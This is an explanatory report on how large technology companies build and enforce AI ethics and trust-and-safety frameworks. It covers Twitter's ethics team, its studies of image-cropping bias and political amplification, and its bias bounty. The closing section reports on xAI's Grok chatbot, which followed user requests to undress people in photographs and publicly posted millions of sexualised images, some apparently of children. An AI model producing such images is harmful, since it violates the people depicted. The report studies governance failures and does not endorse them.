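# Trust and ethics frameworks for AI at large technology companies: how they are built and enforced

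## What these frameworks consist of and how to tell whether one binds

A large technology company's trust and ethics framework is the set of written rules, review procedures and specialist staff it uses to decide what its AI products may do. Much of it is voluntary, in that the company writes the rules, employs the people who apply them, and can change both. Two kinds of specialist team handle most of this work. Responsible AI teams look for and try to reduce harms that the company's own AI systems may cause, such as a loan-scoring model turning down one group more often than another. Trust and safety teams set and enforce the rules on what users may do and post on a service.

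Responsible AI programmes spread from about 2018, when Google published its AI principles. The first version of Microsoft's internal standard followed in 2019, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of the people who do this work. In the early studies, individual advocates usually took it on, improvising tests for bias, often after a public incident. From 2023 on, researchers found dedicated jobs, routine tests and oversight committees. A business survey in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* similarly found that the share of organisations with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Priorities have changed less, and more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies put this work behind the rest of AI development.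 Most of the studies rely on interviews, so the review's findings are largely practitioners' own accounts, and five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research.

### The layers of a framework

Companies name the layers differently, but the order is usually much the same. To see how the layers fit together, suppose a photo-sharing company plans a tool called Top Shot, which ranks the pictures in a user's album and puts the best one at the top of their profile. The model learns what "best" means from the likes on earlier photos.

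The top layer of a framework is its principles, a short public statement of values. Microsoft lists six: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Fairness clearly applies to Top Shot, which may learn to prefer light skin or young faces because the likes it learns from reflect the prejudices of the people who gave them. But the principle gives engineers no test to run and no score to reach. Some companies go little further than this. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) describes group-wide charters that nobody enforces and that serve mainly as points of reference.

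An internal standard turns the values into requirements that a product team must meet and document. For Top Shot, it might require the team to measure how often the model passes over darker-skinned people in otherwise similar photos, record where the training data came from, and name one person who answers for the results. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is one such standard. These requirements can still be vague. Deng and colleagues count more than 100 studies in which tools and guidance were too abstract for real design and development work.

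Risk assessment then separates routine products from dangerous ones. At Microsoft, employees answer a few factual questions about a product, such as whether it processes faces and whether children can use it, and an automatic system shows them which requirements apply. Top Shot's team would answer yes to both questions and get a longer list. Next, the team tests the model by measuring its choices on a fixed set of photos and by red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully. A tester might find that Top Shot, which learned from likes, keeps picking beach photos of fourteen-year-olds.

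Fixing such a fault usually means giving something up. When Microsoft tested its image generator MAI-Image-1, reviewers saw that it could add children to scenes when the user had not explicitly asked for them. The company made its filter more sensitive and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures.

Launch review is the check that a model or product must pass before release. People outside the product team read the test results and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves model releases, and the many applications that run on those models go through separate expert reviews. Top Shot's reviewers could pass it, pass it for adults only, or send it back.

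If the company also sells the ranking model to other businesses, it needs use restrictions, which are rules on what customers may do with a product. Companies usually put these rules in an acceptable use policy that forms part of the contract. The policy might forbid customers from ranking job applicants by their portraits. Outsiders can read such a policy but can rarely tell whether anyone enforces it. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), which covers the large general-purpose models that many other products are built on, found little indication that developers will share figures on enforcement.

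Once the feature is live, staff monitor it by reading complaints, searching the logs for misuse and following what journalists and researchers find. Microsoft has also written response plans for 13 types of AI incident. Top Shot's framework might be tested when a researcher shows that the feature passes over women in headscarves. Someone would need the authority to switch it off, and would need to have been given that authority before the problem became public.

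The last layer is a route for taking disputes to executives or the board. Suppose the reviewers want to hold Top Shot until the skin-tone gap closes, but the product manager has promised it for the summer and thinks the gap is too small to matter. At Microsoft, the dispute could in principle go to a Responsible AI Council under the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The council holds quarterly oversight meetings, and the responsible AI leaders meet regularly with a board committee. Employees can also raise AI concerns through the whistleblower process.

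The seniority of a body's members is a poor guide to its power. Google's AGI Futures Council deals with artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks). Its members include senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, but its assigned role is only to offer perspectives and recommendations. A less senior forum at DeepMind approves releases.

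### Responsible AI and trust and safety

Top Shot has so far fallen under responsible AI, because the company built the model and any harm would come from the model's output. If a user had instead uploaded a stolen nude photograph, the case would have gone to trust and safety.

Trust and safety is the older field. *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology*, by Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan, describes how it grew up with the commercial internet. Companies kept its methods largely confidential, partly to keep abusers from learning them. A milestone came in 2018, when practitioners shared facts and data about their work at a public conference. The team may sit inside or outside the legal department, depending on the company.

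Trust and safety work depends on slow investigations by experts as well as content moderation, and it reaches well beyond social media. People often equate the field with moderation, which *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) describes as a combination of algorithmic detection and human review. Shulruff and Menking (2026), who interviewed 47 trust and safety professionals for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, point out that most people in the field are not moderators. Some work on marketplaces, dating apps or smart-home devices.

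Trust and safety has also had more legal backing than responsible AI. Online safety acts in Australia, Singapore, Britain and the European Union require platforms to identify, reduce and disclose risks (World Economic Forum, 2024), so a trust and safety manager can often cite a statute. Responsible AI staff have had to rely more on their company's own principles, but this is changing. In Stanford HAI's survey, 43% of organisations named the EU's AI Act as an influence on their responsible AI decisions in 2025.

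Generative AI has largely merged the two. Suppose a new version of Top Shot generated pictures from typed requests instead of choosing among existing ones, and a user asked it for a degrading picture of a classmate and posted the result. The post would break the rules that trust and safety staff enforce, and the company's own model would have made the picture. Deleting the post and suspending the account would not stop the model from making another, and retraining the model would not remove the copies already in circulation. The company needs people who can change the model and people who know how abusers behave to work on the same case.

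Some companies have begun to organise themselves this way. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) looked at social platforms with built-in AI tools and found two, LinkedIn and TikTok, that claim to add protections when a user shares the tool's output, beyond the safeguards in the tool itself. Pinterest's terms for business customers instead make anyone who uses or publishes an output "solely responsible" for judging whether it is suitable. At Google, the head of trust and safety and DeepMind's head of responsibility both signed the announcement of the latest responsible AI report (Richardson and King, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, 2026).

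Younger AI companies, by contrast, built a model first and a trust and safety team later. *Generative AI regulation can learn from social media regulation* (2024) found that they had no teams on the scale of those at social media companies.

### Central teams and embedded staff

A company can put its specialists in a central team that serves the whole firm or embed them in product teams. The main argument for a central team is independence, since its members do not report to the manager whose launch they may delay. They can also build scarce expertise and apply the same rules to every product.

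Central governance teams can be distant from the people whose work they oversee. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) followed a governance team at a technology organisation through much of 2023, with researchers sitting in on its meetings and those of the project teams. Practitioners felt little connection to the governance process and resisted it, which was a more pressing problem than the need for better tools. Central teams also often lack the power to enforce their guidance. Many hand out toolkits and templates without requiring anyone to use them, and *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework* reports that such material is more likely to be used when it is built into the software that developers already work with.

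Embedded staff know the product and hear about ideas early, but they share the product team's deadlines. In many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners had to fit their checks into timelines and budgets set by the product side, which left room only for superficial testing. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a startup where one governance officer had been working alone to translate legal requirements into technical language. After a workshop with the whole team, others could see the work and shared in it. Even so, seven of eight participants agreed that governance requirements compete with product quality for time and resources, and the officer kept final responsibility. Eight people at one startup are weak evidence about a company the size of Google, though the larger literature describes the same conflict over time.

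Microsoft has both a central Office of Responsible AI and "champions" inside the product groups. This is probably the best arrangement for a large company, because embedded staff can catch a fault while the design can still change, and central reviewers can refuse a launch without stopping their own project. Large companies can afford both. In Stanford HAI's survey, 41% of organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. The arrangement still doesn't settle who has the final say when the central reviewers and the product group disagree.

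### Five questions

A company can have all of these layers and still release whatever its product managers want. Deng and colleagues point to legal research on a similar problem in anti-discrimination law, under which employers built up procedures that courts took as evidence of diligence even where practice had not changed. Critics who suspect AI companies of doing the same call it ethics washing. Five questions help to tell whether a framework binds, and they apply equally to Twitter, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

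1. Does review come early enough to change the design? By the time Top Shot reaches launch review, the decision to learn from likes is months old. Reviewers can add a filter, but they will struggle to reopen that choice. Deng and colleagues list review at the very end as a recurring way for the work to fail. Early review can have real force: in *Making the Right Thing* (2025), practitioners compared several AI concepts before building any of them and rejected some mainly on ethical grounds.

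2. Who decides when reviewers and the product team disagree? A framework that binds names a person or body with the authority to settle the matter. Review boards are still fairly rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority. Shulruff and Menking heard a similar complaint from trust and safety staff, which they sum up as "responsibility with limited autonomy".

3. Can anyone stop a launch or a sale? The number of reviews is weak evidence on this. Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, which indicates how much work the reviewers had. A product that the company delayed, withdrew or declined to sell, at some cost to itself, is much better evidence.

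4. Is there a record that outsiders can check? Companies write most of the public accounts of their own frameworks, and they have lately disclosed less about their models. On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they make public, the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then dropped to 40 in 2025. Leaked documents, court filings and regulators' findings are harder to dismiss than a progress report. They also tend to appear only after something has gone wrong, so they make frameworks look worse than they may be on an ordinary day.

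5. Does the rule survive a change of owner, strategy or government? A company can rewrite its own principles whenever it likes, as Google did in 2025. A contract or a statute is harder to drop. Law also matters before it takes effect, because the mere prospect of regulation leads companies to create roles and set aside budgets for this work. Presumably the reverse holds too, and a government that makes clear it will not regulate weakens the hand of the people inside who argue for restraint.

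## Twitter's machine learning ethics team and its image-cropping study

Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team left a fuller public record than most groups of its kind. It published its studies and much of its code, and it paid outsiders to find faults in one of Twitter's own models. That makes it possible to compare what the team found with what the company then did. (The team's initials spell META, but it had nothing to do with Facebook's parent company, which took the name Meta in October 2021.)

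### What the team could do

The team existed by September 2020, when Kyra Yee was a research engineer on it. It became well known under Rumman Chowdhury, who became its director in early 2021. Chowdhury had led responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, then founded a startup to help companies audit their AI models. Twitter hired her and her staff within about two months. Her title was engineering director, so the team belonged to the part of the company that built the models. The team also brought in outside critics. According to eMarketer's *As ethical AI teams proliferate, will Big Tech listen?*, Kristian Lum, known for research on machine learning in criminal justice, became head of research, and Sarah Roberts of UCLA became a consultant.

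Twitter publicly launched its "responsible machine learning" programme on 14 April 2021, according to The Star's *Twitter unveils algorithmic fairness initiative* (2021). The ethics team led the programme's company-wide working group, which had members from technical, research, trust and safety, and product teams. Twitter announced that the ethics team would look for unintended harms in the company's algorithms, help decide which to tackle first, and share the findings inside and outside the company. The company said this work might lead it to change a product or remove an algorithm, or might produce no visible change, but its announcement did not mention any power to stop a launch.

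Chowdhury similarly told Tech Brew, in the interview *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment*, that she wanted the team to be "trusted consultants" to the engineers who owned the models. She was working on a method for sorting those models by risk. The owners would answer questions used to place each model in a high, medium or low tier, and the ethics team would then test it with the people who ran it. She said she would be disappointed in a job that only involved publishing papers, since academics could do that, and that the point of working inside a company was to change its products. To do that, she relied on regular meetings with senior executives. This was a reasonable approach, but it made the team's influence depend on those executives' continued support.

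The company also promised three studies. The Next Web listed them as an analysis of the image-cropping algorithm, a comparison of timeline recommendations across racial groups, and a study of how Twitter recommended political content in seven countries. The cropping study came out in May 2021 and the political one in October.

### How Twitter cropped photographs

Cropping photographs to a similar size makes a feed look tidier and lets it hold more posts. From 2018, Twitter used a machine learning model to choose which part of each photograph to show. The model predicted *saliency*, or how likely people are to look at a given part of a picture. It learned from public datasets that record where people looked when researchers showed them images.

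*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) describes how the system crops a picture without input from the person who posts it. A model scores each point on a grid laid over the picture. If the scores on the left and right halves are nearly the same, the system crops to the centre. Otherwise it trims either the width or the height, keeping the highest-scoring point inside the frame. It repeats this for each preview shape that different devices need.

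On Friday 18 September 2020, Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted that Twitter's cropping algorithm favoured his own white face over a Black colleague's. Thousands of people joined in over the weekend, and many ran their own tests. One uploaded a picture of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the Senate, and the preview showed McConnell. Others complained that the crops showed women's bodies and cut off their heads. According to Texas Public Radio (2020), Twitter replied that its testing had found no evidence of racial or gender bias but that it had more analysis to do.

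Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), published on 1 October, described how the company had tested its cropping model before launch. Staff had put two faces from different groups side by side, checked which one contained the point the model scored highest, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. With only 200 trials, chance alone can move the result by about seven percentage points either way, so a model that chose white faces 54% of the time would usually have passed. Twitter said it should have published the method at the time so that others could check it. Before it had any new results, it also promised to rely less on automatic cropping and to give people more control over how their pictures looked.

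### The study and its results

Yee and two colleagues, one from the ethics team and one from a Twitter research group that worked on its content models, repeated the test on a larger scale. They collected 4,073 photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, because it recorded each person's gender and ethnic group. They dropped groups with too few pictures, which left Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six pairings, they drew one photograph at random from each group, joined the two side by side, ran the model and noted whose picture contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times per pairing, giving a margin of error of about one percentage point.

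If the model treated the groups alike, each would win half the time. The gaps were modest but well outside the margin of error, as Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported:

| Comparison | Favoured group | Distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 8% |
| White and Black people | White people | 4% |
| White and Black women | White women | 7% |
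| White and Black men | White men | 2% |

An 8% distance from parity means that the algorithm selected the woman about 58 times in 100 and the man 42. The widest gap Yee and colleagues describe was between white women and Black men, with the white woman selected 63.5% of the time. So users had been right that the algorithm favored white people, though single examples like the McConnell picture made the effect look far stronger than it was.

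The study found less evidence for the complaint about women's bodies. The researchers tested 100 pictures of women and 100 of men, all in a tall format likely to show the whole body. In each group, at most three pictures were cropped away from the head, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt. The researchers acknowledge that this was a preliminary check, with only 100 pictures per group.

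It is less certain why the model favoured white faces. When the team scored each photograph separately and compared the scores afterwards, the preference for women remained, but the preference for white men over Black men reversed. The rest of the picture therefore affects a face's score. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, and the researchers suggest that lighter skin stood out against them. A Twitter user's informal experiment is consistent with this. In 92 trials with faces on a plain white background, the model favoured Black people. The researchers consider contrast only a plausible explanation and stress that it would not excuse the result. They also did not check whether the bias came from the eye-tracking data.

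### Argmax bias

One cause was how Twitter used the scores. The cropping system always chose the highest-scoring option, however narrow its lead. Yee and colleagues call the resulting distortion "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for the option with the highest value.

Always cropping to the higher-scoring face can turn a small difference in average scores into a large difference in who appears. Suppose a model gives faces from one group an average score of 0.52 and faces from another an average of 0.50, a 4% difference. Individual scores vary independently in a bell curve around those averages, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The two groups overlap almost completely, so nobody would notice the difference from a handful of scores. If a picture contains one face from each group, the difference between their scores has an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.07 (0.05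 times the square root of two). That difference is above zero about 61% of the time, so the first group appears in the preview for 61 pictures out of 100 and the second for 39. If the system instead picked a face at random, with chances in proportion to the scores, the first group would appear in about 51.

Repetition worsens the problem with the argmax rule, which always crops to the highest-scoring point. Suppose a news photograph shows two people whose faces score 0.53 and 0.52, and 10,000 users post it. The rule crops to the first person all 10,000 times, and anyone scrolling past would take that person to be the subject of the story. A random choice in proportion to the scores would have shown the second person nearly 5,000 times. On social media a few pictures get most of the shares, so a crop decided by a small difference in scores can reach a huge audience. Yee and colleagues left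 measuring the size of this effect on Twitter to later work, so the arithmetic is better established than the effect on real users.

The obvious remedies also have drawbacks. Random selection could make the same picture look different each time someone posted it, and the crop would sometimes land on a patch of wall. Averaging the best few points avoids that, but in a picture of two people standing apart, the average may fall on the empty space between them.

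### Why equal numbers would not have been enough

The study measured *demographic parity*, which requires the model to choose each group at about the same rate. The model fails if one group's rate divided by the other's falls below 1 by more than an agreed tolerance. For men and women the ratio was 42 divided by 58, or about 0.72, which clearly fails at any tolerance people normally use. A company could have responded by adjusting the model until the ratio reached 1.

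Yee and colleagues argue that measuring demographic parity is not enough. It counts how often each group appears, but the harm that most worried them, which they call representational harm, depends on what a picture means to viewers. Cropping a Black person out of a photograph of software engineers has a different meaning from cropping a Black person into a photograph of criminals, yet both count the same in the total. Likewise, a crop that shows a woman's torso because of the number on her shirt looks the same to viewers as one that shows it for any other reason, and a model with perfect parity would still make such crops.

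They also argue that people post their photographs to express something and may want attention on a part that strangers would skip. They therefore reject automatic cropping's assumption that every image has a best crop, or at least an acceptable one, which a computer can work out from other people's eye movements.

These arguments are persuasive for cropping, partly because Twitter could easily show the whole picture instead. They would be harder to apply to a system where some selection is unavoidable, such as a feed that must put one post above another. The numbers were still useful, because without them only anecdotes would have contradicted Twitter's earlier finding of no bias.

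### What Twitter changed

In March 2021 Twitter began testing phone apps that showed photographs of standard proportions in full, and in May it released the change to everyone. It also added an accurate preview of how a picture would look once posted. Twitter cropped very long or wide photographs to the centre. In September a spokesperson told Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) that removing the old cropping model was "a work in progress" and that the website had not yet been updated.

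Users' complaints started the change, so Gizmodo (2022) was only partly right to credit the ethics team's research. Twitter's leaders promised to cut back automatic cropping in October 2020, before the larger study had produced results and before Chowdhury joined, and she has said that the company's response came before her time. The research may still have kept the company to its promise, because doing nothing would have been awkward when its own team was about to publish proof of the bias. It also gave Twitter a reason to remove the model instead of correcting it.

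But the process came late for a safeguard. The model had been cropping images for more than two and a half years when the complaints began, and Twitter had about 200 million daily users by 2021. Twitter's only known check before launch was the test with 200 trials.

### Paying outsiders to find more

The study covered two genders and two races. To look further, the team borrowed an idea from computer security, where companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report flaws. From 30 July to 6 August 2021, anyone could use the cropping model's code to look for harms and compete for a prize by submitting evidence. Twitter (2021) described the contest as the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty.

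Chowdhury had first thought of such a contest three years earlier at DEF CON, a hacking conference. With about four weeks to prepare, she took the plan to the chief technology officer, Parag Agrawal, who approved it, and then to the chief executive, Jack Dorsey. Legal, security, marketing and budget questions followed. Jutta Williams, the team's product lead, told Tech Brew that reminding people of Agrawal's support helped resolve them. The code was also already public, which helped.

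Williams had eight entries on the last night and about four times as many by the next morning. Four judges, some from Twitter and some from outside, scored them on the type of harm, its severity, and the number of people affected. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected to counting the number of people affected, because the worst harms often fall on small groups, such as trans people, and the scoring gave researchers less reason to study them.

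Five winners shared $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL, won $3,500. He generated artificial faces, altered their features slightly, and looked at how the model responded, according to Sims in *Twitter's image crop algorithm prefers younger, lighter, more feminine faces, study finds*. The model gave higher scores to faces that were slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine. The second-prize entry showed that the model rarely picked out people with white hair, and the third showed that it favoured English text over Arabic script in memes. Other prizes went to a finding that it favoured emojis with lighter skin, and to a method of avoiding the crop by adding a border to the picture.

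The contest was good value for so little money. Within a week, outsiders had found biases concerning age, weight, disability and language that Twitter's own researchers hadn't tested for. Twitter concluded that the biases seemed to come from the core model and often from its training data, a point the May study had left open, and said it would use the scoring system in its internal risk assessments. But this model was easy to open to scrutiny because Twitter had already partly retired it. Twitter also described the contest as a one-off in its rules. Chowdhury hoped to make it a permanent programme, which would have meant inviting the same scrutiny of models that Twitter still needed.

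### Political content in seven countries

The study of political content examined how Twitter ranked posts in its main feed, the Home timeline. Since 2016 Twitter had ranked them by their predicted relevance to each user. When it introduced the ranking, it left out a random 1% of all users, who continued to see posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. By 2020 this group included nearly two million daily active accounts. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group with a sample of 4% of the other users, who had the ranked feed.

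The researchers measured *amplification*, which is how much more likely users with the ranked feed were to see a set of posts than users with the chronological feed. If 4% of people with the chronological feed saw a party's posts and 6% of people with the ranked feed did, the amplification is 50%. A post counted as seen once half of it had been on the screen for half a second. They applied this measure to 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Spain, Britain and the United States, from 1 April to 15 August 2020.

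In six of the seven countries, the ranking amplified the main party of the right more than the main party of the left. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where the ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Britain the figures were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Parties of the far left and far right generally got less amplification than moderate ones, contrary to what many people had supposed.

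Among individual politicians, some in each party gained enormously and others lost, and party did not predict which. Individual and party results can differ because a party's reach counts each person once, even if that person sees several of its politicians. For example, if two parties have two politicians each, every politician might reach 100 people on the chronological feed and 200 on the ranked one. If one party's politicians reach separate audiences on both feeds, the party's reach grows from 200 people to 400. If the other party's politicians reach separate audiences on the chronological feed but the same 200 people on the ranked one, the party's reach stays at 200, even though both politicians doubled their own. Which comparison matters more depends on whether the concern is fairness to candidates or what the public sees.

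The team also studied links to American news outlets, using two published lists that rate outlets from left to right. Using one list, the team found that the ranking amplified partisan-right outlets slightly more than partisan-left ones. Using the other, it found that partisan-left outlets were clearly amplified the least, while most of the remaining categories were amplified by similar amounts. This evidence is much weaker than the party figures because the result depends on which list is used.

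Random assignment strengthened the experiment, but the two groups were not isolated from each other. People with the chronological feed still saw posts that others had found through the ranked feed and shared. The researchers expect this to have shrunk the differences, so the real effects are probably larger. Twitter had also used comparisons between the groups to improve its ranking over the years, so the system being studied kept changing.

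### Why one finding changed the product and the other did not

Twitter published the political results in October 2021 and said it needed to find the cause before it could decide "what, if any, changes are required". In posts quoted in Engadget's *Twitter says its algorithms amplify the ‘political right’*, Chowdhury said her team would examine the cause. As far as the public record shows, Twitter never changed the ranking in response.

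Part of the reason was uncertainty about the cause. The ranking combined many models, each of which predicted whether a user would like, share or reply to a post. Right-wing politicians might have posted in ways that drew more replies. Williams said in Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* that the weighting of recommendations might be partly responsible but that the cause "could be so many different things". Even a full explanation might not have settled what to do. If the gap came from users' behaviour, closing it would have meant limiting the reach of politicians because of their party, and Chowdhury said that nobody wanted Twitter to socially engineer people's voices.

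Cropping presented none of these problems. Almost everyone agreed that the crops should not depend on skin colour, and Twitter could remove the model without finding out exactly why its crops did. Users liked the result. The ranked feed, by contrast, was the main thing people used Twitter for, and any change would have affected how long they stayed. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Those who moved to the ranked feed used the service more than those who stayed with the chronological one (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

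The same experiment found that the ranking promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional news media, and that moving to the ranked feed shifted people's views on current political issues somewhat to the right. By then the company had a new owner and had had plenty of time to change the ranking. The result therefore can't show that the cause Chowdhury's team was looking for was still there, though it suggests that nobody had corrected the general tilt to the right.

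Publishing the political study still took some courage. Other companies were treating such research as a threat at the time, most visibly Google, which had dismissed the two leaders of its own AI ethics team. But Twitter's team could only report an embarrassing fact about the company's most important algorithm, and others would decide what to do next.

### The end of the team

In late 2021 Platformer's reporter warned that teams like this were fragile and could disappear through budget cuts or a reorganisation. A change of owner ended Twitter's team before either happened. While Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter was pending in 2022, the company shelved the team's work, according to Chowdhury's account in The Quint. The staff used the time to publish their findings. Business Insider reports that three weeks before the takeover they posted a paper on bias in content moderation to an open-access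 service, where it did not have to wait for peer review. Several more papers, on misinformation and algorithms, followed around the time of the sale.

Musk completed the purchase at the end of October. Mass layoffs began on the evening of 3 November, and Chowdhury lost access to her work email. Lum wrote that the company had laid off the entire team except for one person, who resigned later that month. Twitter disbanded its human rights team in the same round and continued to cut trust and safety staff afterwards.

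Chowdhury saw more than cost-cutting in the layoffs. She told Wired that many people saw ethics teams as part of a "woke liberal agenda" when their work was scientific, in remarks republished by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. In *I Watched Elon Musk Kill Twitter’s Culture From the Inside*, Chowdhury (2023) wrote about the harms that unchecked power in technology can cause. Twitter's email to staff gave only a financial reason for dismissing about half of its roughly 7,500 employees. The ethics team lost nearly everyone, which suggests that the new management considered it dispensable, perhaps out of hostility to its work or because it brought in no revenue. Twitter did not immediately answer when Gizmodo asked whether work on AI accountability would continue.

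Joan Deitchman, a senior engineering manager on the team, said that its research on amplification had stopped, along with its push for more transparent algorithms and more choice for users, and its work building tools for ethical AI. Fortune (2023) reports that former staff described important new research on political bias. Chowdhury said this research might have helped Twitter avoid unfairly penalising certain viewpoints, which might have interested a new owner who cared about free speech.

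The work the team had already released survived. Other researchers can still use the cropping paper, its code and the bounty's scoring system, and the apps already showed uncropped photographs. Work that depended on being inside the company was lost, including the risk tiers for Twitter's models, the search for the cause of the political gap, and the team's access to two million daily users who had never had a ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues, working without the company's help, had to recruit participants through a polling firm. Just under 5,000 people finished the study, and only 784 let the researchers record what their feeds contained at the start.

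## X and the Grok image-editing scandal of 2026

In the last days of December 2025, users of X (Twitter until July 2023) began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. Within two weeks it had produced millions of sexualised images, mostly of women, and thousands appeared to show children. xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes Grok and owns X.

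### Safety staff after the takeover

The layoffs that ended Twitter's ethics team also reached trust and safety. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, got the numbers by using its legal power to demand answers from platforms. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) sets the company's staffing on the day before Musk's purchase beside its staffing seven months later:

| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
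|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | -30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | -80% |
| Content moderators, employed directly | 107 | 51 | -52% |
| Content moderators, on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | -12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | -78% |

X supplied these figures itself, so they are unlikely to exaggerate the cuts. The 30% figure probably understates what X lost. Contract moderators, who review posts one at a time, made up most of the total, and X kept nearly all of them, but it let go four in five of the engineers, who were best placed to build defences against new kinds of abuse.

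Soon after Musk's purchase, the median time to answer a report of hateful conduct rose from 10 hours to 12 for public posts and from 16 to 28 for direct messages. The share of reports that the company upheld hardly changed and stayed under 1%. Musk had promised a content moderation council with "widely diverse viewpoints", but in December 2022 the company dissolved its existing Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers, and it told eSafety that it had not set up another such body.

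Those figures end two and a half years before the Grok scandal. X made a further cut in November 2025, laying off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety, according to a report by The Information cited by CNN's Gold in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*.

xAI had never built up much of a safety staff. For most of 2025 its AI safety team, which was supposed to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three members. Two people familiar with the company gave that number to The Washington Post's Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams. A few senior leaders at xAI shared the remaining responsibility for product safety and for how the model behaved.

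### Two companies and one chatbot

Grok, xAI's model, has an official account on X. A user could tag the account under someone else's photograph and ask for a change, and Grok would alter the picture and post it publicly from that account.

X's safety team had "little to no oversight" over what Grok posted, according to Gold's sources at the two companies. Siddiqui and colleagues heard that safety staff at X had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, who may be the same people, and neither company answered the reporters' detailed questions. But the accounts are consistent, and either could plausibly explain why warnings at X did not change the model at xAI.

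X's existing tools were also poorly suited to the problem. Platforms find most child sexual abuse material by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal images. A newly generated image is not in any database, so this method misses it. X's staff, who had no control over the model, therefore had no reliable way to detect such material when the model produced it.

### Warnings and loosened rules in 2025

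xAI at first told workers on several teams to skip sexual material when they labelled data, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. In the spring of 2025, the company asked employees who helped shape Grok's answers to sign a waiver accepting that they would handle such material, and by summer the instruction to skip it had gone, Siddiqui and colleagues report. Musk had by then left his post in the US government and was spending much of his time at xAI. In meetings he promoted a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to the chatbot. xAI released flirtatious AI companions, and in August Musk publicly promoted a "spicy mode" for explicit content.

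People were already using Grok to undress others in images. One worker on the image generator estimated that it had complied with about 90% of such requests since the spring. That figure is one person's impression, but the problem was public by June, when a post about it on X drew more than 27 million views.

X's safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in 2026, alleging that it fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, shortly before he was due to present them to its leaders (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claim yet.

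Musk, however, "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator at a meeting late in the year, according to one of Gold's sources. At about that time, three of xAI's senior safety staff announced that they were leaving: the head of product safety, the leader of safety work on the model's later training and reasoning, and the leader of work on its personality and behaviour. Neither Gold nor Siddiqui and colleagues say why the three left. Another former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

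xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children. A filter to enforce these rules was technically possible. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a company can scan a picture for children and make the model more cautious when it finds one, although this slows answers, uses more computing power and causes some harmless requests to be refused. Microsoft accepted similar drawbacks for its own image generator.

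The staff cuts probably made the scandal worse, since a team of two or three cannot test an image editor properly before millions of people get it. But X's remaining safety staff did foresee the danger and report it. A larger team with no more authority would probably have sent more warnings to the same managers, under an owner who wanted fewer restrictions.

### The flood of images

xAI's image-editing tools reached X in December, and anyone with an account could use them. The trend may have begun with adult performers who asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves as advertising, according to Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content. Other users soon made the same requests about women who had not agreed to it. On 31 December Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini, and interest exploded. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. In the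 next nine it posted more than 4.4 million, according to The New York Times's Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

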